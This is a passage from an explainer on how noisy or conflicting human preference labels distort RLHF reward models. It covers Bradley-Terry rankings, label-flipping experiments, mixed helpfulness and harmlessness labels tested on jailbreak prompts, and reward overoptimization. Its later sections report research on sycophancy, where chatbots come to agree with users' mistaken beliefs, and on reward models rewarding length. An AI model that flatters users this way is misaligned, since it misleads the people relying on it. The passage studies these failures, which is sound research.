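The survey beats both other answers and has the highest average value. The list of questions still gets the highest score because it wins so often against reassurance. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores predict that the survey will beat the list only 46% of the time, although it wins 60% of their actual comparisons. If the developer had left out the reassuring answer, the survey would have come first. The choice of weak answers to include can therefore determine which of the stronger ones gets the highest score.

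Uneven mistakes could produce the same table. Suppose everyone would rank the survey first, the list second and the reassurance third if they understood all three. But the survey is so technical that labelers misjudge 40% of the comparisons that involve it, and only 10% of those between the other two. The list would again score highest. This second reading is an inference from the theorem, and it suggests that random mistakes can change the order of the scores as well as shrink the gaps between them if some answers are harder to judge than others.

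The theorem assumes unlimited data in which labelers compare every pair of answers equally often. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and reward models generalize across prompts, so their actual rankings may differ from the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when labels follow two different standards. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They had an AI model relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

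| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed labels produced a compromise that neither group of labelers had asked for. The researchers got better results from a reward model that estimated a range of scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the harmful answer scored higher in only 13.4% of pairs, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

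Ali and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together. Toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they used toxicity ratings alone, and emotional awareness improved no more than it did with emotional awareness ratings alone.

### Experiments with spoiled labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random labeling mistakes by adding some to the training data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

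Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model was still right more than 61% of the time with 30% swapped and fell to chance at 50%. The average gap between scores shrank faster than accuracy did. It halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The gap for a close comparison should halve at 25% under the formula for random flips, between the two measured values.

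Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, so they could miss a good deal of the damage from noisy labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held up well when labels were randomly flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random and 53.2% when all were. Accuracy on the safety questions stayed high until all the labels were random, perhaps because those questions have clearer answers.

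The flips also made Wu's reward models rely more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. The flips weren't chosen to favor longer answers, so the model apparently relied more on length as the labels became less informative. A chatbot trained on its scores might therefore learn to write needlessly long answers.

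Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close comparisons reversed 40% of the test predictions, compared with 23% for the clear ones.

Wu concludes that mistakes on close calls are especially harmful, which is worrying because people are most likely to make mistakes there. But Wu reversed people's choices on every close comparison, whereas labelers who can't decide and guess will still be right about half the time. The experiment is therefore a better model of a shared misconception about subtle differences than of ordinary indecision.

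Estimates of how many real labels are wrong depend on what counts as wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If these were all random flips, the reward gap the model learns for a close comparison would be only about 22% of its true size. But some of these labels may be sincere choices by people with unusual tastes.

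The same uncertainty affects attempts to clean the data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted comparisons from HH-RLHF by robustness and found that a reward model trained on the robust ones gave better results after reinforcement learning. But when Ali and colleagues kept only answers that all raters agreed on, toxicity fell least. Filtering can remove mistakes, but it can also remove a minority's preferences and much of the data.

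### Acceptable answers that lose

Pooling labels can also hide answers that most people would accept. Chua and colleagues let Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

Three participants judged each prompt, and they accepted more than one answer in 70% of the 321 resulting sets of judgments. Picking one winner per prompt would discard the other popular answers. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business communication.

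Chua and colleagues then counted how often each position in the list of answers, A, B or C, would win.

| Position | Prompts won | Prompts with majority support | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

C had majority support almost as often as A and B, although it looks unpopular if only wins are counted. Ties probably account for much of the difference in wins. In 44 prompts, no single answer had the most support, and one would expect A's large lead if ties went to the answer listed first.

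The researchers' calculation discards the losing answers, but they did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model would score every answer, and two equally popular answers would get about the same score. One of them would be lost later, when the developer trains the chatbot to prefer the answer with the slightly higher score. Forced choices make this more likely, because labelers who accept both answers still have to pick one, and they may pick it for a trivial reason.

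### Ranking systems and training against a score

The comparison with search tests fails here because training changes the chatbot in response to its scores. Voorhees ranked 33 search systems that stayed the same whatever the judges decided, and mistakes about individual documents mostly canceled out in the averages. A chatbot in training learns to produce whatever scores highly, including answers whose scores are too high by mistake.

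Suppose a chatbot writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model's scoring errors are independent of the answers' quality and vary as much as quality does. Averaging all 64 scores makes the typical error an eighth as large as in a single score. But if the developer picks the answer with the highest score, about half of that answer's apparent advantage will be error. The chosen answer will still usually be better than average, so random error reduces the gain from selection without reversing it.

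Wu tried this kind of selection with real reward models. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on swapped labels selected the answers they scored highest from groups of up to 64. Wu then scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been swapped at random, the winners were no better than answers picked at random, but the faulty reward model's own scores for them rose steadily as the groups got larger. The highest score in a larger group tends to be higher even if the scores are meaningless, so a developer can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether training is working.

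Preferences that labelers share are a more serious problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. With two possible answers, the ideal result is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^(s × (a − b))

Here s is the strength of the training, or how much the developer values a higher score over staying close to the original model. If 60% of labels favor A, the score gap is 0.41, and each unit of s multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. The table applies this to two chatbots, one that gives A half the time before training and one that gives it a fifth of the time.

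| Strength of training (s) | A, starting from 50% | A, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

With weak training, the first chatbot matches the 60/40 split, but with strong training it almost never gives the answer that 40% of labelers preferred. In a search test, the same split would give one system a modest lead and change nothing else.

If A agrees with a user's mistaken belief and B corrects it, the second column describes a chatbot becoming sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues looked for this in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made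 a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the formula predicts.

The researchers suggest that labelers may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive or because the labelers share the user's mistake. The researchers expect sycophancy to be worse when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by having someone else label half of the comparisons.

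The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training may also lead a chatbot to write responses unlike any the reward model learned from, and recommends collecting new labels as training proceeds. Search researchers face a milder version of this problem when developers tune systems against the same relevance judgments for years. Parry and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their test.

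### More labels from more people

Random mistakes largely cancel in a large and varied dataset if they are spread evenly, and developers have far more data than any search test. With 16.1% of labels flipped, a majority of 25 labels on similar 60/40 comparisons would favor the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, but a majority of 1,000 labels would almost never do so.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The models got steadily better at detecting answers that were well written but wrong, irrelevant or incomplete. The larger ones also improved on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. This suggests that votes from strangers with many different standards contain a lot of usable information about quality.

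But neither more data nor larger models consistently improved results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues think style is partly responsible. Their models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of the tests favored longer or more elaborate answers. Another possible reason is that these tests record the opinions of particular people, which votes from a different group can only partly predict.

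More data doesn't remove a bias that labelers share. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons in their analysis and still find a bias toward agreement. Recruiting a wider range of people helps only if their biases differ. Inconsistent ratings can also be biased in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, the average harm rating shifted.

More data doesn't settle a conflict of values either. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a million labels will measure the split very precisely, and a chatbot trained hard on the result will still give A. A different pool of labelers might split 45/55, and then the people who want A would lose out instead. Information about who is asking can help. The admissions chatbot could serve both groups of students if it were told which ones needed financial aid, but anonymous labels don't contain that information,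 however many the company collects.
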